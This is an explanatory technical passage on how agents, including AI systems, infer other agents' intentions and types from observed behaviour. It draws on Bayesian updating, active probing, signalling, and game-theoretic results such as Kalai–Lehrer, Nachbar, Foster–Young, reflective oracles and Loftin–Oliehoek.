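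Getting from even odds to 99% therefore takes about 4.6 / 0.79 = 5.8 observations. The result is very different if selfish agents give 80% of the time instead, perhaps because they care about their reputation.

| | Selfish agents give 30% | Selfish agents give 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A gift adds | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| A refusal adds | −1.95 | −0.69 |
| Average per observation of a cooperator | 0.79 | 0.037 |
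| Observations needed for 99% | about 6 | about 125 |

These are averages, and with only six observations, the observer's confidence depends heavily on chance. A cooperator has a 53% chance of giving all six times, which leaves the observer 99.9% sure that it is a cooperator. It has a 35% chance of refusing once, which leaves the observer 97% sure, and a 10% chance of refusing twice, which leaves the observer only 62% sure.

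*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) gives rough estimates of how many observations are needed to learn an opponent's strategy without a list of possible types. If the opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, the number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in the estimated probabilities, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. If the opponent repeats a cycle of P moves, the paper's minimum is P + 1, which covers one full cycle and one more move to confirm it. That is optimistic unless the observer already knows the cycle's length. For example, if a three-move cycle produces cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate, the observer still can't rule out a cycle of four or more moves.

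Having only a few possible types to consider makes inference easier, but it can still take many rounds. In one of the games that Sobotka and colleagues gave to language models, the opponent played action A either 28% or 63% of the time, depending on its type. Each round adds about 0.26 on average to the natural log-odds of the true type, so an ideal observer starting from even odds needs 17 or 18 rounds to reach 99% certainty. After eight rounds it would typically be a little under 90% sure, so a model could reasonably still be uncertain at that point.

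The same sums show how much an observer should forgive when agents sometimes act by mistake. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move comes out wrong with probability ε. They compared two hypotheses about the last h rounds, that the opponent meant to cooperate throughout or that it meant to defect throughout. The most defections an observer should put down to error is

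½ × (h + prior log-odds of cooperative intent / ln((1 − ε)/ε)), rounded down.

A cooperation and a defection carry equal weight in opposite directions, so an observer that starts at even odds infers the opponent's intention from whichever move is more frequent. At 10% noise, it still concludes that the opponent meant to cooperate after two defections in five rounds. After three, it reaches that conclusion only if it was at least 90% sure of it beforehand.

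### When hostile agents are rare

If only one agent in 100 is hostile, the total for "hostile" starts at −4.6. The observer then needs as much evidence to reach even odds as it would need to go from even odds to 99%, so reaching 99% takes twice as much evidence as it would if the observer had started at even odds.

Suppose ten of 1,000 agents are hostile. Hostile agents ruin a shared job 90% of the time, and the others ruin one by accident 5% of the time. If each agent does one job, the hostile agents ruin about nine and the others ruin about 50. An agent that ruins a job therefore has only about a 15% chance of being hostile, even though hostile agents are 18 times as likely to ruin one.

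| Jobs seen | 1% of agents are hostile | 10% are hostile | 50% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruined | 15% | 67% | 95% |
| Two ruined | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |
| One ruined, one done well | 2% | 17% | 65% |

In the last row, one good job almost cancels one ruined job. An observer therefore has to count successes as well as failures, because if it records only failures, it will eventually suspect everyone.

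The second row assumes that accidents are independent. If a harmless agent ruined the first job because it misread its instructions, it will probably ruin the second for the same reason, so the second failure is weak evidence of hostility.

If the observer accuses the agent of sabotage when the probability of sabotage is 15%, it will be wrong 85% of the time. But an 85% chance of a good partner is below the 90% needed for a job where the possible loss is nine times the gain. When hostility is rare, most agents that set off an alarm are innocent, so the observer should start with a mild response, such as checking the agent's work.

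### Ten agents at once

If each of ten agents is cooperative, neutral or competitive, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. If the agents are independent, the observer can keep a separate belief about each one instead of tracking every combination, and multiply the probabilities when it needs to know how likely a combination is. At six observations per agent, it needs about 60 in total.

If an agent's attitude depends on its partner, the observer needs a belief about how each of the ten agents regards each of the other nine, or 10 × 9 = 90 beliefs. At six observations per belief, that takes 540 observations. If the observer only needs to know how each agent will treat it, ten beliefs are enough, but it then learns less from what the agents do to one another.

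Agents may not be independent of each other. They may belong to teams, and ten agents can divide into teams in 115,975 ways, compared with 52 for five agents. They may also share an origin. If all ten run the same program with the same instructions, only three joint descriptions remain, and six observations of any of them are enough to describe all ten. But ten copies passing the same test provide little more evidence than one copy passing it, because if one had failed, they all would have.

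Shared results also link beliefs that were independent. Suppose two agents work on a job together, each has a 10% chance of being a saboteur, and the job fails exactly when at least one of them is. After a failure, each is a saboteur with probability 53%. An observer that multiplies these two probabilities will conclude that there is a 28% chance that both are saboteurs, but the correct figure is 5%. If the observer later clears one agent, it should become certain that the other is a saboteur, which it can't do if it tracks the two beliefs separately.

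### Choices that separate the types

An observer that can choose which interactions to watch, or arrange them, needs far fewer. Expected information gain measures how much an observation should reduce uncertainty. The observer's uncertainty is its entropy,

H = −(sum over types of p × log₂ p),

which is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the observer is certain. The expected gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the observation, with each possible result weighted by its probability. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) traces this measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley on the design of experiments, and describes recent systems in which language models use it to choose which question to ask.

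Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be cooperative (λ = 1) or selfish (λ = 0). Each type picks the option it prefers 90% of the time.

| The agent's options (own payoff, other's payoff) | Cooperative agent picks the first | Selfish agent picks the first | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) or (3, 0) | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| (4, 4) or (5, 0) | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

In the first choice, the option that is better for the agent is also better for the other party. Both types prefer it, so an observer learns nothing about the agent's type, however many times it watches. In the second choice, the agent must give up 1 point for the other party to gain 4, and about three observations are enough to reach 99% confidence about its type. By comparison, each gift in the earlier example provides 0.30 bits of information if selfish agents give 30% of the time, and 0.014 bits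 if they give 80% of the time.

How much a choice reveals also depends on which types of agent the observer is considering. A competitive agent with λ = −1 values (4, 4) at 0 and (3, 0) at 3, so it would pick (3, 0) in the first choice. That choice is therefore a good test for competitive agents, even though it can't separate cooperative agents from selfish ones.

If λ could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the observer can search for it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. An agent that gives up c so that another gains b shows that its λ is above c/b. A sacrifice of 1 for a gain of 2 tests whether λ is above 0.5. If the agent accepts, a sacrifice of 3 for a gain of 4 tests whether it is above 0.75. Without noise, three such choices narrow the range to an eighth of its original width.

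Information is useful to an observer only if it could change what the observer does. Take the earlier 75% threshold, where trusting a good agent gains 1 and trusting a bad one loses 3. An observer that is 60% sure the agent is good would abstain. Seeing the second choice in the table first would raise its average payoff from 0 to 0.42, because it would trust only an agent that picked (4, 4). An observer that is 97% sure would gain nothing from the same observation, because even a selfish choice would lower its belief only to 78%, which is still above the threshold.

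### Acting in order to learn

Sometimes the observer has to create the situation that reveals the other agent's goal. Hu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games*, studied a game in which a follower tries to stay at M times the leader's position, and the leader doesn't know M. If the leader stays close to zero, the follower's path is nearly the same whatever M is. The leader has to depart from the route its own task calls for in order to learn M.

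Hu and colleagues varied how much weight the leader put on its task relative to learning. As this ratio rose from 0.5 to 100, the information about M in the follower's path fell from 0.146 to 0.001. A leader that made no effort to learn still had a large error after 30 rounds, so additional data did little to make up for uninformative interactions. However, the follower did not know that the leader was studying it, and they left deliberate distortion by the follower to future work.

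A self-driving car merging into traffic must also infer whether another driver will yield. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) presents a controller that estimates how likely the other driver is to be aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It chooses movements that should reduce the entropy of that estimate, while keeping the risk of the worst outcomes within a limit. In 500 simulated merges it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for three other methods. It sometimes failed in dense, fast traffic, where it had little room to test how other drivers would react.

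These probes are also designed to influence the driver. When two cars reach an intersection together, the controller edges its car forward, and the other driver takes this as a commitment to go first and yields. The controller may then become more confident that the driver is cooperative, but it has only seen how the driver responds to a car that pushes in. The same driver might have gone first if the car had waited. That difference hardly matters for a merge, but it matters more to an observer that wants to know whether the agent will help without pressure.

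An observer also has to decide when to stop probing. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, measure confidence by "clarity", which is 1 / (1 + the variance of the observer's estimate). Equal amounts of evidence raise clarity by less each time. For example, when the variance falls from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/3, clarity rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and then to 0.75. The controller adds a penalty proportional to 1 − clarity to the cost of each plan, so the incentive to probe shrinks as the observer learns, and no fixed stopping point is needed. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra cost of probing is at most the weight of this penalty times (1 − clarity), apart from errors in solving the planning problem.

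Low clarity also makes the controller keep a larger safety margin. Wang and colleagues used 2,880 simulated merges and crossings to compare the full controller with versions that lacked some of its parts.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best guess as true | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probing, fixed margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
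| Probing, margin shrinks as clarity rises | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

Fixed caution caused the fewest collisions but was the slowest. The controller gained most of its information early, then continued with its task. It did only modestly better than the best rival method, at 94.6% against 92.6% in merging. Every test involved just two vehicles and a driver whose character stayed the same.

An agent can probe an opponent by cooperating with it. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, Mahadew and Shock's agent chose its moves partly for what they would reveal about the opponent's rule. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating was the more informative move in the early rounds because it showed whether the opponent would cooperate in return. At 10% noise, both players cooperated in about 70% of rounds. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information from the agent's planning, mutual cooperation stayed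 below 20% at every noise level. But the benefit depended on the partner having a fixed rule. When two of these agents played each other at 15% noise, mutual cooperation fell to 25%.

By contrast, defecting to expose Grim can do lasting harm. Probing can also reveal information about the observer. *InfoChess*, a game introduced in 2026, is built entirely around this trade-off. Each player repeatedly tries to locate the opponent's king while revealing as little as possible about its own position.

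When agents would gain from understanding each other, they can do the opposite and make their own intentions easy to read. Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, simulated pairs of cars that cross an intersection without knowing how aggressive the other is. To each car's cost they added

η × (the other car's estimate of its aggressiveness − the true value)²,

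so that a car does better if its movements correct the other's mistakes. The table covers 300 crossings per method.

| What each car does | Collisions | Average control effort | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the other already knows its intent | 13 | 4.92 | 1.59 s |
| Allows for the other still learning | 4 | 4.86 | 1.60 s |
| Also signals its intent (η = 1) | 0 | 5.44 | 1.50 s |
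| Prepares for the worst case | 2 | 6.23 | 1.65 s |

Signalling took about 12% more effort than learning alone, but it made crossings safer and faster. Planning for the worst case took even more effort and did not prevent every collision. Signalling requires each car to know how the other updates its estimates, which is realistic for cars that share a design but doubtful otherwise.

### Instructions, promises and costly signals

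Agents that can talk can reveal their goals much more quickly. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023), 120 people watched a human character and a robot work together in a maze to reach one of four coloured gems. Half the participants also saw an instruction from the human character at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

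In one maze, the human could walk straight to the green gem, the red gem was closest to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were closest to a blue door. A request to unlock the blue door therefore suggested that the human wanted the yellow or blue gem. It also made green less likely, because someone who wanted the green gem would not have needed help.

Ying and colleagues modelled this with inverse planning, using a joint plan for the human and robot for each possible gem. To weigh the instruction, the model picks out the robot's important actions in each plan, such as unlocking a door, and a version of GPT-3 estimates how likely a person would be to use that instruction to ask for those actions. The table shows the average probability assigned to the true gem.

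| | First judgment | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, actions only | 23% | 44% | 92% |
| People, with instruction | 51% | 56% | 94% |
| Model, actions only | 25% | 55% | 98% |
| Model, with instruction | 64% | 65% | 99% |

People who had seen only a one-sentence instruction and no movement were more accurate, and agreed with each other more, than people who had watched half the actions without the instruction. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.96 when both had the instruction, but at 0.87 when the model ignored an instruction that people had seen. Actions were still necessary because the instruction usually left two gems possible.

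The human character had no reason to mislead anyone, because a false instruction would have sent the robot to the wrong door. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff and commit nobody to anything. An observer learns most from such messages when the agents' interests coincide. In Dafoe and colleagues' example of the two researchers, Column could tell Row which problem to work on, and Row could believe it. When interests conflict, an observer learns most from actions. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent that plans to defect gains if its partner cooperates, so it will promise to cooperate as readily as an honest agent would.

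If cooperators promise to give 98% of the time and selfish agents 95% of the time, a promise adds only ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.03 to the log-odds that an agent is a cooperator. An actual gift in the first example adds 1.10, about 35 times as much. Declining to promise subtracts 0.92, so it can be more informative than promising. A promise can also make later actions more informative. If cooperators who have promised to give fail to do so only 2% of the time, and selfish agents still fail 70% of the time, a refusal to give after a promise subtracts 3.6 instead of 1.95.

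A costly signal is more convincing if the cost would deter an exploiter. Suppose an honest partner will earn 2 points a round over ten rounds, and an exploiter plans to cheat immediately for 8. If each must first pay 10 to join, the honest agent gains 10 overall and the exploiter loses 2, so only the honest agent has a reason to pay. A fee of 5 would not separate them, because the exploiter would still gain 3. A deposit of 10, returned after ten honest rounds, would work as well as the fee of 10 and let the honest agent keep all 20 points.

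The observer has to compare the size of the sacrifice with what an impostor could gain from being trusted. An exploiter that expects to steal 30 will pay the fee of 10, so a modest gift before a very valuable job is weak evidence of cooperativeness.

### Watching how an agent treats others

An observer can often learn from interactions it takes no part in, as the Bayesian Reciprocator did in public games. Watching takes little effort and carries no risk of provoking the agent, and there may be many more of these interactions than of the observer's own. But the agent may treat the observer differently from others.

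Suppose half of all agents treat everyone alike, and the other half decide separately about each partner. Either kind is as likely as not to cooperate with any given partner. If the observer sees an agent cooperate reliably with one partner, the chance that the agent will cooperate with the observer rises from 50% to 75%. Even hundreds of further interactions with the same partner won't raise it more, because they don't show whether the agent would cooperate with anyone else.

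| Different partners the agent has treated well | Chance it treats everyone alike | Chance it will cooperate with the observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 94% |

Changing partners helps here too, as it did in separating an agent's tastes from its altruism. An observer with time to watch 20 interactions will usually learn more about a stranger from five with each of four partners than from 20 with one. If the agent treats those partners differently, its general reputation is a poor guide, and the observer will need some direct experience with it.

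## Whether an agent that is itself learning can be predicted

The calculations in the last section rely on an agent's type staying the same while the observer gathers evidence. An agent that is also learning about the observer will change its behaviour as it learns, but its way of learning may stay the same. A learning rule is a policy that depends on the history of play, so the observer can treat it as a type and apply Bayes' rule as before.

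Including that rule in the observer's list of types is difficult because each agent's behavior depends on its beliefs about the other. Neither can finish its own list without knowing what is on the other's.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that two agents who are both learning can come to predict each other. In their model, two players play a game repeated forever. Each knows its own payoffs, has private beliefs about the other's strategy, and plays a best response to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, both players will eventually predict future play accurately. They will also come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which neither could gain by changing its strategy alone.

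A small grain is enough because it limits the observer's total error. If the observer gives the true strategy a prior probability of w, it gives every sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the true strategy does. The log-likelihood ratio between the true strategy and the observer's forecasts can therefore never exceed ln(1/w), and every bad forecast uses up part of that allowance. With two actions, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is wrong by ε or more is at most

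ln(1/w) / (2ε²).

For errors of 0.2 or more, the limit is 29 rounds if w is one in ten, 86 if it is one in a thousand, and 173 if it is one in a million. If w is zero, there is no limit.

These figures don't help much when there are only a few interactions. An observer that will meet an agent ten times could be wrong all ten times and still be within the limit. The forecasts also become accurate only for situations that occur, so an observer that always cooperates can't tell Grim from an unconditional cooperator. The guarantee also holds only if play goes on forever. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that when the number of rounds is large but finite, the same condition doesn't ensure anything close to a Nash equilibrium.

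*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small list of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. Each strategy cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player with beliefs about these strategies does best to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect for good, which is itself a strategy on the list. Two such players will either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

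Adding tit-for-tat to the list removes this property. A player that expects the other to defect soon may defect first and then want to return to cooperation in case the other is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy on the list does both.

### Why the right list is hard to write

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show how a reasonable-looking list of possible behaviours can fail in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and estimates that probability from past rounds. In almost every round, one choice is better given the estimate, so each player picks it for certain while expecting the other to randomise. Their choices change as their estimates change, so neither player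 shows heads with a fixed probability, which is the only behaviour either had considered.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that a longer list of strategies cannot fully solve the problem, because no forecasting rule can predict every possible strategy. For any rule, there is a strategy that plays heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 50% or less, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 in every round. Every list must therefore leave some strategies out. A player can still learn if its opponent has no reason to use the missing ones.

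Nachbar considers lists of strategies drawn up without assuming how the players will end up behaving. These lists don't depend on the payoffs and treat both players alike. A list that includes a strategy also includes its simple variants, such as the one that swaps heads and tails. For each strategy that randomises, the list includes a deterministic strategy whose moves the randomising one could have produced by chance.

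For any deterministic strategy that the matching player might use in matching pennies, the other player might use a simple variant that always shows the opposite coin. If the matching player can learn to predict this variant, it won't keep losing every round when it could toss a coin and win half the time, so its original strategy was not a best response to its beliefs. The same argument rules out every deterministic strategy on the list. It also rules out the randomising ones, because randomising is optimal only if every strategy it mixes is optimal. Each player therefore ends up using a strategy that the other was certain it would not use.

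For example, each player might list every strategy the other could be using that remembers only the last five rounds. A player needs a longer memory to profit from what it learns about such an opponent, so its best response is not on the opponent's list. Two agents that each kept a library of non-learning types would have the same problem.

Nachbar's theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some games with a common interest, however patient the players are. It also applies to many other games if the players are impatient enough. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is the better action in any single round. Nachbar argues only that caution and rationality don't guarantee that learning will succeed, not that it is likely to fail. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later generalised the result.

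In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on a list. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games. This is encouraging for cooperation because partners who want to coordinate benefit from being predictable, unlike players of matching pennies.

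### Prizes of unknown value

Even with a better list, players may be unable to predict each other if they don't know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young show this with a version of matching pennies in which the loser buys the winner a prize.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a cola |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

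They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending on heads. A predicts tails, so A plans to show tails. But if B is also good at predicting, B will expect A to show tails and will show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Any other pair of firm predictions fails in the same way, because one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

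Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising and the other knows the probabilities. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both choices are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose that buying either prize costs B 1, that B values the chips at 2, and that B thinks there is a 60% chance A will show heads. Showing heads is then worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 to B. Showing tails is worth 0.6 × (the value of the cola) − 0.4 × 1, which equals 0.2 only if B values the cola at exactly 1. If B values it at 1.01, showing tails is worth 0.206, so B will certainly show tails.

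B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and on what has happened so far, so it can't adjust to make the two choices equal. How much B likes cola doesn't affect the forecast directly, because A doesn't know that and can respond only to what B has done. After ten days, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so B could have at most about a million different forecasts. If the other values are fixed, each forecast makes B indifferent at only one value of the cola. If the cola's value could be any number in a range, the probability that it is exactly one of the values that make B indifferent is zero.

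So on any given day, at least one player is predicting badly. It thinks there is a real chance that the other player will make one choice, when that player is certain to make the opposite one.

This argument assumes that players care only about the current day, but Foster and Young prove a theorem that also covers patient players. They start with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. They then change each payoff slightly by a random amount that only the player concerned can see. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of its forecasts falls to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. If the payoff changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player is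 certain never to learn to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use. Play also never settles near an equilibrium.

The proof begins with the assumption that both players predict well over many consecutive rounds. Neither can then expect to win much, because the other would have to expect to lose. If either player strongly favoured one action, the other would foresee this and exploit it, so both must randomise in each of these rounds. A player that does so must be indifferent between, for example, showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout. The probability that its payoffs make it indifferent is again zero.

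The theorem doesn't rule out an outside observer predicting average behaviour. When both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, each responding to how often the other has made each move, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. An observer could learn those frequencies even though the players can't predict each other's next move. An AI system that is still choosing whom to work with may need to know only what agents usually do. Once it joins in, the others respond to its moves, and it no longer has the advantage of observing from outside.

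The result also depends on perfect rationality. When B values the cola at 1.01, tails is worth 0.006 more than heads. A perfectly rational B then shows tails 100% of the time, but a B that follows the exponential rule with β = 1 shows it 50.15% of the time. A forecast of 50% is therefore very wrong about the first B and almost exactly right about the second. Noise in an agent's choices can make its behaviour easier to predict, even though it makes its goals harder to infer.

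*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of this nearly rational kind. Each player holds a hypothesis about its opponents' strategies, plays close to a best response, and adopts a new hypothesis when recent moves contradict the old one. Hypothetical Minds does much the same with a language model.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike and colleagues found a much larger list that contains its own best responses. They first had to deal with the circularity. If agent A predicts agent B by running B's program, and B's program predicts A by running A's, neither calculation ends.

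Their agents consult an oracle instead. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. This one determines whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. It is called reflective because the program may itself consult the oracle.

Leike and colleagues avoid a paradox by letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, the threshold in the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 50%, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then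 exactly 50%, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random. In matching pennies, the player who wants the coins to differ is in the same position as this program, since it tries to do the opposite of what the other player predicts.

The list consists of every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It therefore includes every policy an ordinary program can carry out, including all those that learn. It also includes best responses, because an agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action a is worth 0.7 to the agent and action b is worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

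(0.7 − 0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.65,

and asks whether this is greater than 50%. If the answer is yes, the agent takes action a. If the two actions are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. Since best responses are on the list, each agent can give positive probability to what the others are really doing, even when they are learning about it in the same way.

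Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem requires each randomising strategy to have a deterministic counterpart, but some on this list have none. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can be changed by any real number, but programs can't represent every real number. The oracle also influences the exact forecasts, so it can make two actions exactly equal in value, which almost never happens in Foster and Young's setting.

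#### When the agents don't know the game

A grain of truth may not be enough for agents that also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The player that wants a match wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But if each starts out almost certain that any change will leave it with nothing forever, neither will test that belief and find out that it is false.

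Thompson sampling solves this problem by making agents explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates its beliefs and picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all agents do this with a list of hypotheses built using a reflective oracle, the probability that each is playing close to a best response rises towards 1. This holds for any game that a program can simulate, even if the agents don't know at first that other agents exist.

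Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and don't explore deliberately. They supply that proof, extend the oracle to more than two actions, and treat unknown games more fully.

#### Why this is not yet a practical method

No program can compute a reflective oracle in the ordinary sense, but some reflective oracles are "limit-computable". This means that a program's successive guesses can get as close as desired to the right answer, although nobody can tell how close they are at any point. The program in Leike and colleagues' proof finds such an oracle by answering more and more questions with increasing precision, and revising earlier answers when it finds a contradiction. They call their solution "purely theoretical" but think it might lead to practical approximations.

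All the agents must also use the same oracle, because different reflective oracles can break ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in the real world, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Unfamiliar agents from different developers would have no obvious way to agree on an oracle.

Such a broad list also slows learning. The simplicity prior described earlier gives a program of 1,000 bits a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. By the earlier formula, an observer could make errors of 0.2 or more in about 8,700 rounds before it learned to predict that program.

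Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, such as other AI systems built from the same base model. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that the other agent will make the same choice it does. Its expected payoff is −1 × q − 5 × (1 − q) if it cooperates and −3 × q if it defects, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

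Classical game theory rejects this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other agent's, and defecting is better whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues defend the reasoning for agents that are part of the world they are predicting. An observer that has just met a stranger may still have little basis for estimating q.

### When one wrong move can't be undone

An agent trying to cooperate needs more than accurate predictions, because the moves it makes to learn may change how its partner behaves. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) illustrates this with a repeated game between Alice and Bob. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

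| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two strategies, and Alice doesn't know which. In one, he plays 1 as long as Alice plays 1, but if she ever plays 2, he plays 3 forever. In the other, he plays 2 as long as Alice plays 2, but if she ever plays 1, he plays 3 forever. If Alice knew Bob's strategy, she could get a payoff of 2 in every round. If she guesses wrong on her first move, she gets 0 in that round and 1 in every round after it.

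Suppose Alice first plays 1 with probability q and never changes a choice that works. Her long-run average is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q if Bob wants her to play 1, and 2 − q if he wants her to play 2. The lower of these is highest when q is one half, so the best average she can guarantee is 1.5.

After one round, Alice knows exactly which strategy Bob is using, but the knowledge is useless if her first move was wrong. Over 100 rounds, the wrong first move leaves her with 99 points instead of 200. She would get 195 if Bob played 3 for only three rounds and then gave her another chance. The earlier calculations about testing a partner were based on a loss limited in this way. When a test can end cooperation for good, the possible loss grows with the number of remaining rounds.

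Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge that such an unforgiving partner may seem unrealistic, but an agent might reasonably switch to a safe but less rewarding strategy if its partner did something unexpected at the start. For example, a company might permanently withdraw an AI agent's access to its systems after one suspicious request.

### A partner that always needs more patience

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem shows that Alice can't be sure of learning to cooperate, even if Bob forgives mistakes. They measure her success by adaptive regret, the difference between the average reward she could have earned with the best fixed action from the start and the average she did earn. Unlike external regret, adaptive regret accounts for how Bob would have reacted to that action.

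They define a forgiving partner, which they call "open-ended", as one for which the long-run result of committing to an action doesn't depend on what happened before. Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and she gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning algorithm she might use, there is a forgiving partner against which her adaptive regret is at least

½ × ((N − 2) / N)²,

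less an amount that can be as small as desired. The bound is 0.06 with three actions, 0.32 with ten and 0.48 with 100, and it approaches one half as N grows. With enough actions, Alice can therefore lose nearly half of the largest possible payoff, even though Bob would have cooperated fully with the right fixed action.

To prove this, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a different Bob to defeat each kind of learner. Suppose first that Alice always eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her only if she plays the action she was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, she probably never tries it again, and she continues to match him only about 10% of the time.

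Suppose instead that Alice never stops exploring. Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action and plays at random for that long. If she stayed longer, he would match her from then on, whichever action she had chosen. But she nearly always switches first, so every action looks equally bad to her. The bound in the theorem is lower than either of these losses because an algorithm can also decide at random whether to settle or keep exploring.

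Both constructions require Bob to know Alice's learning algorithm, and very few real partners would behave as he does. The theorem shows only that no algorithm works with every forgiving partner. If Alice's algorithm mixes settling and exploring, Bob's strategy may also be impossible for a computer program to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed with every forgiving partner that a program could implement.

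### Assumptions that make learning possible

Alice can learn if Bob forgives within a fixed time. For example, if she knows that he responds to a new action within 20 rounds, she can try each of ten actions for somewhat longer than that and keep the best. This takes a little over 200 rounds. Loftin and Oliehoek point to existing algorithms that use this idea.

But many ordinary learners don't respond within a fixed time. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play in the game with payoffs of 2, 0 and 1, and shares Alice's payoffs. If she has played 1 for 100 rounds, he won't switch to 2 until she has played 2 for 101 rounds. If she stops after 50 rounds of 2, she will have got 0 in each of them, although she would eventually have got 2 in every round by continuing. An agent that gives equal weight to its whole history becomes slower to respond as that history grows.

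Bounded memory avoids this problem. If Bob's behaviour depends only on Alice's last k actions, then once she has repeated a new action for k rounds, nothing she did before that affects him. This assumption is plausible for tit-for-tat, or for a program known to keep only a short record, but much less plausible for people or for AI agents that keep notes on everyone they have worked with. Even if a partner's memory is limited, k may be larger than the number of interactions Alice will have.

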